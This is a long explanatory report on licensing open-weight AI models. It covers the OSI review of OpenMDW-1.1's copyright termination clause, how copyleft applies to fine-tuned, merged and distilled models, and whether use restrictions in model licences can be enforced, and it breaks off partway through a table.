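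For decades, open source licences have included clauses that withdraw rights from people who sue over patents. Dolan separates the question of which lawsuits trigger these clauses from the question of what the person who sues loses. Early licences such as the IBM Public License had the broadest triggers, which could include even patent claims unrelated to the program. Later licences mostly limited the trigger to claims about the licensed work. The penalty never became uniform. Under Apache-2.0, a person who sues loses only the patent licence, while under the Mozilla Public License 2.0 and the Open Software License 3.0, both OSI-approved, they lose the copyright permission as well.

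A copyright trigger is much rarer. Dolan found one approved example, the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which ends if someone sues a contributor claiming that the program infringes any intellectual property. He said he didn't know the licence well and suspected few others did. OpenMDW's clause was based directly on one of NVIDIA's own licences. Some companies go further. Meta's Llama licences, for example, also end when someone sues over the model's outputs.

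### The OSI's review of OpenMDW

Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 13 August 2026. Approval matters because the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) accepts only OSI-approved terms for weights. The OSI's review list had received 102 messages by the end of the month, according to the OSI's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026).

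Dolan argues that nobody should be able to tell a court that a work is unlawful while relying on a licence to use it. In 2004 the likely threat to a software project was a patent claim, so Apache-2.0 dealt with patents. Developers now train models on huge numbers of existing works, and the likely threat is a copyright claim. Dolan recalls the company SCO, which claimed that the Linux kernel infringed its rights while continuing to distribute the kernel. He argues that under OpenMDW, a company like SCO could still sue and win every remedy, but would have to stop using the work it was suing over.

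Chestek answered that a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, whereas copyright infringement requires copying, which somebody chose to do. In the exchange that Dolan reproduces, she described a programmer whose MIT-licensed package ends up in a model release without its notices. If the programmer uses that model and sues, they lose the licence to it, even if the publisher broke the MIT terms deliberately. She called this "antithetical to open source principles". Dolan replied that the programmer would hardly want to keep using the model and could choose from many others. He also rejected an exception for good-faith claims, because every claimant would say it applied.

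Richard Fontana, of the software company Red Hat, asked how much a person would lose. Fontana (2026) found a Python script, latex2html.py, in NVIDIA's release of the model Nemotron-Parse-2.0 on Hugging Face. The script is several hundred lines long and converts tables from LaTeX, a typesetting format, into HTML and other formats. It has nothing to do with machine learning and no licence notice of its own, but the repository's licence file puts all source code under OpenMDW-1.1.

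Fontana described how someone who sues over the model could lose the right to use a table-converter script in an unrelated project. If the script turned out to contain another programmer's code, that programmer could lose the right to use the model by suing over the script. Fontana thinks this may violate criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition (OSD), which stops a licence from restricting other software that comes with the licensed program. He argues that the problem is easy to miss because the same licence covers both the model and the script.

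McCoy Smith, an OSI board member, thought the example showed careless labelling by NVIDIA rather than a fault in the licence, and pointed out that ModelGo defines its materials in a similar way. Fontana replied that publishers commonly mix files like this, so the problem would recur wherever they used OpenMDW. Dolan had already argued that criterion 9 did not apply because the parts of a release are the licensed work, not other software beside it. He also argued that developers of ordinary programs put code, documentation and test data under one licence too.

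Dolan is right that the bundle is normal, but under OpenMDW-1.1 the boundary of the licensed work determines what a claimant gives up by suing. Under MIT, a claimant gives up nothing, so it hardly matters whether a stray script is part of that work. Dolan clarified that Model Materials means what a provider supplies in one release, not everything it has ever published, and he offered guidance encouraging publishers to list the contents. A publisher can already solve Fontana's problem by putting unrelated scripts under MIT and labelling them, but Chestek's objection applies even when the boundary is clear.

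The symmetry argument is strongest when someone claims that the weights themselves are unlawful and weakest when the dispute concerns one replaceable file. Dolan opposed limiting the penalty to the weights because a claimant could then keep the architecture and tokenizer that belong with them. A narrower definition, limited to files the model needs to run, would answer that concern without including table converters.

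The reviewers also disagreed about the standard for approval. Dolan argued that the OSD contains no rule on what may trigger termination, so objections to the clause were proposals to amend the OSD. Fontana pointed to the OSI's published review process, which also requires a licence to provide "software freedom", so a licence can meet all ten OSD criteria and still fail. Smith said that the OSI judges AI licences by both the OSD and the OSAID, and asked anyone who wanted a further test to explain how it would work.

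The OSI had not decided by 31 August 2026. It works in two-month cycles, so a licence submitted in mid-August would not normally be ready for the board before mid-October.

### What the clause means for an author

Suppose a novelist believes that a model under OpenMDW-1.1 has memorised her book. The termination clause doesn't affect her ability to sue if she has never used the model. If she does use it, she can complain, negotiate and threaten to sue without losing her licence, because only an actual lawsuit triggers the clause.

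Whether a lawsuit ends the novelist's licence also depends on what she claims. In the GEMA case, the Munich court found one copy of the lyrics in OpenAI's model and another in the chatbot's answers. A claim about the model would end her licence, but Dolan is clear that one limited to outputs would not. The effect of a claim limited to copying during training is less certain. On a literal reading, the clause doesn't cover it, because the claim concerns the developer's earlier conduct rather than the published files. But if the developer also published the training data with her book in it, the clause would cover a suit over that data.

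She can't avoid the clause by suing someone other than the developer, because it covers claims against "any person or entity", including a company that only hosts the model. In the US, a class action for damages usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out, and the clause leaves it unclear whether staying in counts as voluntary participation.

Dolan's point that other models are available is a good one for a single author, but it is weaker for a newspaper that has built its archive search on the model. The newspaper would have to replace that system and test the new one before suing, so the clause adds to the cost of a claim that may be entirely justified. Dolan says the loss lasts while the suit continues, but the text has no provision for restoring the licence afterwards.

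The clause may also be weaker than either side assumes. If US copyright law doesn't protect model weights, the novelist may not need a licence to run them, and would mainly lose her rights to the code and documentation, along with any patent licence. A publisher therefore can't rely on the clause to deter copyright claims, especially from people who don't use its model.

### Who uses the newer licences

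NVIDIA is by far the most important user of OpenMDW. In May 2026 it announced that it would release future models in four of its model families under version 1.1. In his August submission, Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models and six from Arcee AI under that version. Poolside, which makes coding models, had also adopted it, while ByteDance and IBM had released models under version 1.0.

In a broader count that the OpenMDW project published on 31 August, Cross reports 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers under either version of the licence. NVIDIA published 30 of the 48. The count leaves out copies and conversions that other people made, which would have inflated the total. It comes from the licence's own promoters, but they explain their method, and the figure is modest. Duan's submission put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 1.4 million, though that total includes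 copies.

The project also found that a model's licence label can be wrong. The page for OpenSeek-Small, from the Chinese research institute BAAI, has at times listed a different licence from the one in the repository. Anyone checking a model's terms should read the licence file, if there is one.

ModelGo has hardly any users. Duan's submission listed no projects that used either licence, and Fontana knew of no notable ones in August 2026. Its progress through the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has been slow. Duan first submitted it in February 2025. The minutes in *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (Open Source Initiative, 2025) describe it as the first "serious" open source AI licence the OSI had received, by then in its third revision. The OSI's minutes for January 2026 list it as still under discussion.

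In July 2026 Duan complained that the review had stalled again and asked for either approval or rejection. Smith (2026) replied that repeated revisions had caused part of the delay, and that Zero and Attribution were on the agenda for the board's meeting on 24 September. A share-alike version appeared to have been dropped. Fontana thought approval was unlikely without further significant changes.

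### Which licence suits which release

Apache-2.0 is the best default for a company that releases weights and code together. Its patent licence is detailed, most corporate lawyers already know the text, and its awkward rule on changed files causes little trouble in practice. The OSI has also approved it, so its terms won't prevent the release from meeting the OSAID.

MIT suits a developer who has no relevant patents and wants short terms. A university group publishing a small model is a typical case. The developer should state in the documentation that the licence covers the weights. A business that plans to build on an MIT-licensed model from a company with many patents should ask for express patent terms.

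OpenMDW-1.1 best suits a release that combines weights, documentation and data, when the developer wants one permissive licence for all of them and a clear statement on outputs. The developer should list the files the licence covers and license general-purpose tools separately. Anyone who needs OSI-approved terms should check the OSI's current list first. A developer who likes the single licence but objects to the copyright trigger can use version 1.0, which lacks the trigger but has the same paragraph on clearing rights.

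A publisher, record company or software author who might sue over training data runs less risk using a model under MIT or Apache-2.0, because a copyright suit doesn't end either licence. If they have to use an OpenMDW-1.1 model, they should make sure they could replace it.

Developers who want credit on modified versions could choose ModelGo Attribution, and others could choose ModelGo Zero. Duan says both can also cover models offered only through a remote service, such as a chatbot, which most permissive licences don't address. For now, though, either licence would give every recipient an unfamiliar text to review, and Apache-2.0 already secures credit without that extra work.

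## Requiring derivative models to stay open

Under a permissive licence, a company can fine-tune a published model and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights secret. A developer who wants others to share their improvements can choose a copyleft licence instead. Such a licence defines which later works it covers, specifies what triggers the duty to share them, and makes that duty a condition of the permission to copy. All three elements are harder to apply to a model than to a program.

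### What the GPL, the AGPL and CC BY-SA reach

Under GPL-3.0, anyone who conveys a work "based on" the original must share the whole work and its source. A work is "based on" the original if it copies or adapts the original in a way that needs copyright permission. Conveying a work means enabling other people to make or receive copies.

The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0), from 2007, also requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source of the modified version. Creative Commons wrote CC BY-SA 4.0 (2013) for text, images and other content. People who share an adapted version must put it under the same licence, but they don't have to supply source.

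The table shows what each licence plausibly reaches if copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, copyleft has little hold on them.

| What someone does | GPL-3.0 | AGPL-3.0 | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes fine-tuned weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a source duty |
| Publishes a separate adapter | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Publishes a merged model | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a source duty |
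| Publishes a distilled model | No | No | No |
| Offers the model only over a network | No | Only if they modified it | No |

Fine-tuning closely resembles modifying a program because it starts from a copy of the weights, but it is harder to apply the GPL's requirement to share source code. If weights count as source code, developers can keep their fine-tuning data secret. If weights count as object code, the licence may prevent the sharing it is meant to protect. In that case, a developer who releases only weights under the GPL can still withhold the training data, because owners don't need a licence for their own work. But anyone else who passes the weights on would have to supply source that they never received, so they couldn't lawfully share the model.

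A popular method called LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which software adds to the weights when the model runs. Someone who publishes only the adapter distributes none of the original weights. The adapter is useless without the model it was made for, but that isn't enough to make it an adaptation in copyright law. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a US appeals court held that extra levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D infringed copyright, although the files contained none of the game's artwork, because they continued its story. An adapter doesn't continue a story, so a requirement to keep derivatives open probably doesn't apply to one published alone. If someone distributes an adapter together with a GPL-licensed model, the GPL probably covers both, because its exception for separate works excludes extensions of the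 licensed work.

Merging models by averaging their weights uses the weights of every parent model, so every parent's licence applies. People can combine a GPL-3.0 model with an AGPL-3.0 model, because both licences allow it. But if one parent is under the GPL and another is under a licence that forbids certain uses, nobody can distribute the merged model without breaking one of the licences.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, tested a related case with a program that encodes licence terms as logical rules. They combined PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, with CKIP-Transformers, a Chinese one under the GPL, and offered the pair as a paid service. The program placed the combination under the AGPL and warned that its source had to be disclosed. Because the researchers had set the program to treat weights like source code, the result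 shows how the terms would interact but does not show that a court would enforce them.

A distilled model is trained on another model's answers. Those answers normally contain none of the original model's weights, so the GPL's rule on output doesn't extend the license to the distilled model. The AGPL has the same rule, and CC BY-SA has no terms on output. The result changes if the new model starts from the original's weights, as when a developer deletes part of a large model and trains the rest on the original's answers.

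**Network services.** The GPL doesn't require anyone to share source code just for offering a program over a network. The AGPL does, but only for modified versions. Duan and colleagues' program reported no duty to disclose anything for offering PhoBERT unmodified or for selling text it had generated. A company could try to avoid the AGPL's requirement by leaving a model's weights unchanged and loading a private adapter beside them. The model's owner would argue that the running system is a modified version, and no court has settled the question.

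### Why ModelGo dropped its share-alike licence

Moming Duan also tried to write a copyleft licence specifically for models. In the review thread *Output derivatives clause*, OSI board member Josh Berkus called it the first such attempt he knew of. The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License Version 2.0* (2025) closed most of the gaps in the table. It treated access over a network as distribution, even for an unmodified model. It also counted a distilled model as a derivative if its maker wanted it to behave like the original.

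Duan's motive was fairness. In *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review*, he complained that Llama 2's terms forbade using it to improve other models, while anyone could distil an open model into a proprietary one without even crediting the original.

The OSI's reviewers mainly objected to the licence's scope. The Italian lawyer Carlo Piana argued that copyleft can extend only as far as copyright controls derivatives (Piana, 2025, *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*). Pamela Chestek added in December 2025 that a model built merely to behave like another is very unlikely to be a derivative work. She said the clause therefore restricted other people's software and violated criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition (OSD). Piana agreed and was willing to discuss only attempts to recreate the same expression or protected data.

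The history of free software supports critics of licences that extend their terms to every model with similar behaviour. Stallman's GNU project began as a free replacement for the proprietary system Unix, and its programmers could lawfully imitate what Unix did as long as they didn't copy its code. Such a licence would forbid developers from imitating a model in the same way.

Chestek also doubted that people could tell when the duty applied. Someone on the drafting side replied, in a comment Chestek (2025) reproduces, that licensors would sue only a few commercial users and that the clause would catch only the worst copying. She answered that an unclear duty invites opportunistic lawsuits and deters conscientious individuals, who will avoid a model if they can't work out how to comply. This uncertainty is a serious problem for distillation, because answers from popular models are all over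 the web and end up in other developers' training data.

The licence required distributors to supply the "Source Code Form", defined as the preferred form for modifying and reproducing the material. In October 2025 Piana objected that this label was misleading because the definition included much more than source code. Duan changed it to "Preferred Adaptable Form", but he worried that someone might claim to satisfy even that by offering access over a network, since users can adapt a model's answers through their prompts. The licence also excluded training datasets from the licensed materials, so recipients would not have received what they need to rebuild the model.

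Duan (2025) withdrew the share-alike ModelGo licence from review on 8 December 2025, in the message *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*. He couldn't identify a clear gap for it to fill, and he cited Piana's concerns about the preferred form. In the same message, he dropped distilled models from the scope of the two permissive ModelGo licences.

Citing the lack of a clear gap is surprising, because Duan and colleagues' 2026 paper concludes that people can easily circumvent the GPL and the AGPL. The gap exists, but the reviewers' objections suggest that an open source licence can't fill most of it.

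### Whether training on copyleft material binds the model

Copyleft could also bind developers who never chose it for their models. Coding models are trained on public repositories that include GPL programs, and most language models are trained on Wikipedia, whose text is under CC BY-SA. If those licences extended from the training data to the model, a large share of today's closed models would be in breach.

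The argument that copyleft terms pass from training code to a model relies on memorisation. If a model can reproduce a GPL program almost word for word, its weights arguably contain a copy, as a Munich court found for song lyrics. Anyone who publishes the weights would then also be distributing the program. The GPL permits this only if the whole work is licensed under the GPL, and the model could count as that whole work.

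The GPL acknowledges fair use, and CC BY-SA states that it doesn't apply where a copyright exception covers the use. If an exception permits the training, the share-alike condition doesn't apply to it, though publishing a memorised copy could still need permission.

Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) says that most courts and scholars have hesitated to treat a model as a reproduction or derivative of its training data, except in extreme cases where it frequently reproduces particular works verbatim. It adds that the GPL's wording concerns human-readable source and programs that contain or link to GPL code, and doesn't clearly cover a mass of numbers with tiny traces of such code. It concludes that no settled law automatically places a model trained on GPL code under the GPL.

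Even if the model were a derivative work, the GPL would rarely force a company to open it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers doesn't convey them, so it has no duty to release them. If a company did publish the weights in breach of the licence, a court would normally order it to stop distributing them and pay damages. The company could then withdraw the model instead of releasing it under the GPL. Sometimes no release could comply, because some training sets mix code under incompatible licences, such as GPL-3.0 and GPL-2.0-only.

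The model's output poses a more immediate risk. If a coding assistant reproduces a GPL function and a programmer ships it in a closed product, the programmer has distributed GPL code, whatever the model's own legal status.

### Doe v. GitHub

The best-known US lawsuit on open source code and AI training hasn't settled the question. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, coding tools trained on public GitHub repositories. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code almost verbatim without the authors' names, copyright notices or licence terms, which most open source licences require people to keep.

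After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims remained, none of them for ordinary copyright infringement. Two were for breach of contract. The third relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name. The district court read the DMCA provision as requiring identical copies and dismissed that claim because the programmers had not met the requirement. It allowed the contract claims to continue, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

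On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Writing for the court, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But he held that the tools create new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had violated the DMCA in their handling of the training code. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Another claimant could therefore still raise it.

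The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against a similar claim by music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic*, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

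The ruling makes it harder to enforce attribution through the DMCA, but it doesn't decide whether a model is a derivative of its training code or whether a copyleft licence applies to it. The contract claims were not part of the appeal. Fair use may be a weaker defence against them, but the programmers would have to prove that the companies agreed to the licences and broke them. Even then, a court would usually award money rather than order the release of Copilot's weights.

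### Proposals to make the duty explicit

One response is to clarify how to read the existing licences, without changing them. inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses* argues that the weights inside a free program work like object code, because they determine its behaviour but people can't modify them without the information used to produce them. On this view, the words "preferred form for making modifications" already require that information.

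A note like this is useful when a project's copyright holders adopt it, because it tells recipients what they must supply. It can't create rights in the weights. Its premise is also too strong, since people routinely fine-tune weights without the original data. The note makes compliance hardest for projects that build on someone else's model and never had the data.

Others want new licence terms. In 2025 the academics Grant Shanklin, Emmie Hine and colleagues proposed a "contextual copyleft" licence for code, which would extend the share-alike duty to generative models trained on it. Clear wording would end the argument about what the GPL's drafters meant. But if fair use permits the training, a developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its terms, including the new one.

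*Output derivatives clause* (Duan, April 2026) returns to distillation with a revised share-alike text. It separates modified versions of a model from "Extracted Models", which are trained on the model's output to obtain similar behaviour. Both must stay under the licence, and an extracted model must carry a notice of its origin. Duan says he made the change partly because the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. He concedes that the text doesn't fit the Open Source Definition.

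The revised text is more accurate than the old one because it no longer calls a distilled model a derivative. But it binds only people who accept it or need the permission it grants. Duan mentions that many datasets on Hugging Face aren't labelled with the model that generated them. A developer who trains on such a dataset may never have used the original model or seen its licence, so the duty is unlikely to bind them.

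### What a developer who wants reciprocity can do

| Route | What it can secure | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| AGPL-3.0 on weights and code | Sharing of modified versions, including hosted ones | Good for code; for weights, it depends on copyright |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 on weights | Sharing of published modifications | Depends on copyright; has no network trigger and no patent licence |
| Share-alike licence on a dataset | Sharing of improved versions of the dataset | Fair in the EU and UK, where a database right may apply; weak in the US; unlikely to reach models |
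| Share-alike contract, such as Duan's revised text | On paper, nearly everything, including distilled models | Untested; binds only people who accept it; not open source |

The AGPL is the best choice for a developer who wants reciprocity and an OSI-approved licence. The developer should state that the licence covers the weights and that supplying them at full precision, in a format suitable for further training, satisfies the requirement to provide source. The AGPL allows such a statement as an additional permission. Without the statement, recipients may fear they must supply training data they don't have.

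Adding a duty on distilled models to the AGPL doesn't work in the same way. The AGPL lets recipients remove most further restrictions, although a US district court read that right narrowly in *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2020), a dispute over a database program. Even if recipients could not remove the duty, the resulting licence would no longer be open source.

Under the Open Database License (ODbL), which OpenStreetMap uses, anyone who improves a dataset and publishes a work made from it must also offer the improved dataset. If a model counts as such a work, its developer can keep the model closed but must share the improved data, which may be more valuable to the original publisher than another set of weights.

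All of these routes require the owner to notice a breach. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and reports that more than half of the licence fields were empty. Among chains of models with conflicting licences, 14.0 per cent involved a share-alike model that someone had republished under different terms, rising to 18.7 per cent when a classifier was used to fill in missing labels. These are mismatches between labels, not proven violations, but they suggest that many people overlook the share-alike duty or don't take it seriously.

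A developer can publish a model under the AGPL and sell a separate licence to businesses that want to keep their modifications private, as some database companies have done with their software. Companies with legal departments are more careful about licensing, so they may pay to avoid uncertainty about whether they need permission, even if a court might eventually decide that they never did.

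## Restricting who may use a model and for what, and whether the restriction holds

A copyleft licence controls what people must share and leaves them free to use a model for any purpose. Many developers also want to control how a model is used. They may want to keep it away from scammers, make large companies pay, or stop rivals from training on its answers. Terms like these conflict with the Open Source Definition (OSD), so a model that carries them isn't open source. Whether a developer can enforce such a term depends partly on what it forbids.

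### The main kinds of restriction

Bans on harmful uses are the defining feature of Responsible AI Licences (RAILs). An OpenRAIL licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell a model, but it lists forbidden uses and requires people to pass the list on. The licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Other developers write an acceptable use policy and make it part of their own licence. Meta's policy for Llama 4 (April 2025) bans uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

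Commercial limits depend on who the user is. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company must ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. A company that passes that number later doesn't have to ask. Tech Jack Solutions points out in a guide to Meta's licences that the terms also bar people and companies based in the EU from using Llama 4's multimodal features, which handle images as well as text.

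Some commercial limits appear in "modified MIT" licences, which add a clause to the MIT text. The clause differs between licences, so readers can't tell the limits from the label alone. Moonshot's version for Kimi K2 (July 2025) requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. Mistral's version for its coding model Devstral 2 (December 2025) gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

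Some licences ban using a model's outputs to train rival models. Llama 2's licence (July 2023) banned using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1 a year later, and instead requires people who publish a model trained on Llama's outputs to give it a name that begins with "Llama". Tech Jack Solutions still lists the old ban among Llama's terms, so it is safest to read the licence for the exact version.

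Companies with closed models impose similar bans on their customers. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 forbade using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Such bans also affect open-weight developers, because many of them train on answers from closed models.

| Release | Harmful uses | Commercial limit | Training other models on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (August 2022) | Banned by a list in the licence | None | Allowed |
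| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Banned by a policy | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Banned, except for Llama models |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (licence of July 2024) | Banned by a policy | Paid licence needed above $1 million in annual revenue | Banned for general-purpose generative models |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Banned by a policy | None | Allowed, but a model trained to perform like Gemma stays under Google's terms |
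| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Banned by a policy | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Allowed, with a naming rule |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | No list | Large businesses must display the name | Allowed |

### Who has moved to standard licences

Several developers have since replaced their own licence terms with standard open-source licences. DeepSeek attached a list of banned uses to V3 in December 2024 but released R1 and V3.2 under the MIT licence. Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence for its largest Qwen2.5 model, then released Qwen3 under Apache-2.0 in April 2025. Google moved to Apache-2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta kept its own licence for Llama 4.

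Most popular models don't use custom terms, though observers still describe such terms as common. Stinckwich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that leading releases continue to rely on them, and Dolan told the OSI a month later that the number of custom terms had risen markedly. Both may be right about new licences.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy and 61.4 per cent had a permissive licence. Apache-2.0 covered 223 models and MIT covered 63. The permissive total is slightly high because it includes ten models under one of NVIDIA's own licences, which the OSI hasn't approved.

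A few licences dominate the rest of Hugging Face as well. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (2026), Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues found that 11 licences accounted for 90 per cent of the 637,980 models that had one. They also collected 1,479 further licence names from model pages but could find a text for only 249, so a developer who invents a licence adds to a long list of terms that few people have read.

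### The case for restricting use

A developer that can't monitor or block misuse of its published weights can at least prohibit it in the licence, which may give the developer a legal claim. Meta relied on this argument in 2024, when a US government agency asked whether open models could harm people's rights and safety. Meta answered in part that the Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

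The law sometimes requires a licence to restrict use. The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of generative AI to build in a hidden mark that identifies generated images, video and audio. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep this feature working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Apache-2.0 does not impose this duty on licensees or allow the provider to revoke the licence for this reason.

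Supporters also argue that written limits help well-meaning users. Chae and colleagues say explicit policies let researchers proceed with confidence instead of guessing what a developer would tolerate. They accept that restrictions on conduct are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

### The open source reply

Advocates of open source object on principle to restrictions on use because they think developers shouldn't decide what other people do with a program. They also have practical objections that don't depend on this principle.

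Many of the bans are vague or too broad. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids uses that "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which covers writing a harsh restaurant review. The ban on medical advice applies to a charity that helps patients understand their scan results as well as to a seller of fake cures. Developers don't treat such bans as firm limits. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that models readily answered medical, legal and financial questions even though their makers' terms prohibited using them for professional advice.

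A private company also writes the rules and can waive them. In November 2024, after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built on Llama, Meta said this use was unauthorised. That month it also announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, despite its ban on military uses. This was a political choice that no voter or court had approved, though it can be defended. The Centre for Future Generations cites the alleged Chinese use as evidence that such bans are hard to enforce.

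Different lists of use restrictions are also hard to combine. Chae and colleagues compared the policies for five model families and found that all of them covered harm to others, breaking the law and deception, but they differed on other uses. For example, Google's policy for Gemma covered sexually explicit material, while the Stable Diffusion licence covered medical and legal uses. Someone who merges models from several families has to obey all of their lists. Programmers who combine Apache-licensed libraries don't have this problem because the Apache licence doesn't restrict use.

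Restrictions can also hinder people who look for faults in models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns that terms such as OpenAI's ban on training competing models can limit independent evaluation and attempts to reproduce results. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Midjourney, whose image generator is closed. While researchers were investigating whether such models could reproduce copyrighted works, Midjourney threatened in its terms to "come find You and collect that money" from users whose infringement cost it money. It removed the threat after researchers complained.

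Much of the dispute is about legal uses. Supporters of restrictions draw their best examples mostly from crimes, such as fraud, stalking and sexual images of children. Laws in most countries already forbid these, so a licence that repeats those laws restricts nobody's legitimate freedom but adds little protection. A licence adds most when it bans something lawful, such as military research or automated medical advice, and critics draw their best examples mostly from lawful uses like these.

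### Why a separate policy doesn't restrict an Apache-licensed model

Some developers try to combine a standard licence with a list of banned uses. Alibaba, for example, publishes most Qwen models under Apache-2.0 and has a usage policy on its website. Qwen accounted for 19.2 per cent of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. They left Alibaba's policy out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

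Some argue that Apache-2.0 overrides a policy restricting how a model may be used. The licence grants broad rights to use, modify and distribute the work. It lists all its conditions on redistribution, and none of them limits what the work may be used for. A company that uses a Qwen model for something the policy forbids can therefore show that it complied with the licence that came with the file.

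Chae and colleagues cite section 9 of Apache-2.0 to show that nobody needs to accept the licence, but that section deals with people who offer a warranty when they redistribute the work. Section 9 of the GPL allows people to receive and run a program without accepting the licence. The argument is still sound, because the grant and the list of conditions are enough to support its conclusion.

A developer could try a stronger restriction by making each person sign a contract limiting use before downloading an Apache-licensed model. A court might hold the signatory to that contract. But the signatory could lawfully give the weights to others under Apache-2.0, and those recipients would not have agreed to the limits. If the contract and the licence contradict each other, a court may also prefer the reading that favours the user, because the developer wrote both.

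Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction, but the licence would no longer be open source. The developer would still have to show that the attachment binds the person who broke it.

### Testing a restriction step by step

#### Whether the developer has a right to enforce

The simplest claim would be copyright infringement, because it works against anyone who copies the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it would usually fail in the US. The Copyright Office treats a prompt like instructions to a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer the author. Henderson and Lemley think a developer who selects data and starts a training run has no more control over the individual weights than a user has over a generated picture. They also think weights are too functional for copyright.

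Henderson and Lemley consider two ways around this problem. A developer could rely on its copyright in the inference code, but users can usually run the same weights with other software. The developer could also train the model to memorise text the developer owns, then claim that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would argue this in court, because authors are using the same argument against AI companies.

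Even if copyright covers the weights, a ban on harmful uses may not count as a copyright condition. The terms of the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play on a person's behalf. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used a bot broke their contract but did not infringe copyright. A breach infringes copyright only if it is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and using a bot wasn't. A model license's ban on harassment has the same weakness, so writing it as a condition, as *Jacobsen v. Katzer* suggests, may not be enough to make violating it copyright infringement.

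#### Whether the user agreed

The developer then has to rely on a contract. Few people read online terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a study in which 0.2 per cent of internet users opened the linked terms. US courts still enforce online terms if people clicked to accept them, but usually not if the site merely linked to them, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit said that pages that treat signing in as acceptance fall between these two categories.

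Meta and Stability AI require people to click to accept terms before downloading models from their official pages, which is enough to form a contract with those people. But others often upload copies elsewhere without the terms, and Henderson and Lemley found a website that let people use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms.

#### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

In the US, a contract about material that copyright doesn't protect may also be unenforceable. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. If Congress decided that nobody should own certain material, a company arguably shouldn't be able to recreate ownership through its terms of use. Courts disagree about when preemption defeats a contract.

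*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the decision most helpful to developers. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc with a term that forbade commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online for profit. The Seventh Circuit enforced the term even though the listings were probably not protected by copyright. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Many other courts have followed the decision.

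The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website of song lyrics that it didn't own, and it accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, asked more broadly whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the aims of copyright law. He rejected X's claims over the copying of public posts because the company was building its own "private copyright system".

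Henderson and Lemley apply these cases separately to each kind of restriction.

| Restriction | Courts that follow *ProCD* | The Second Circuit's approach | Judge Alsup's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
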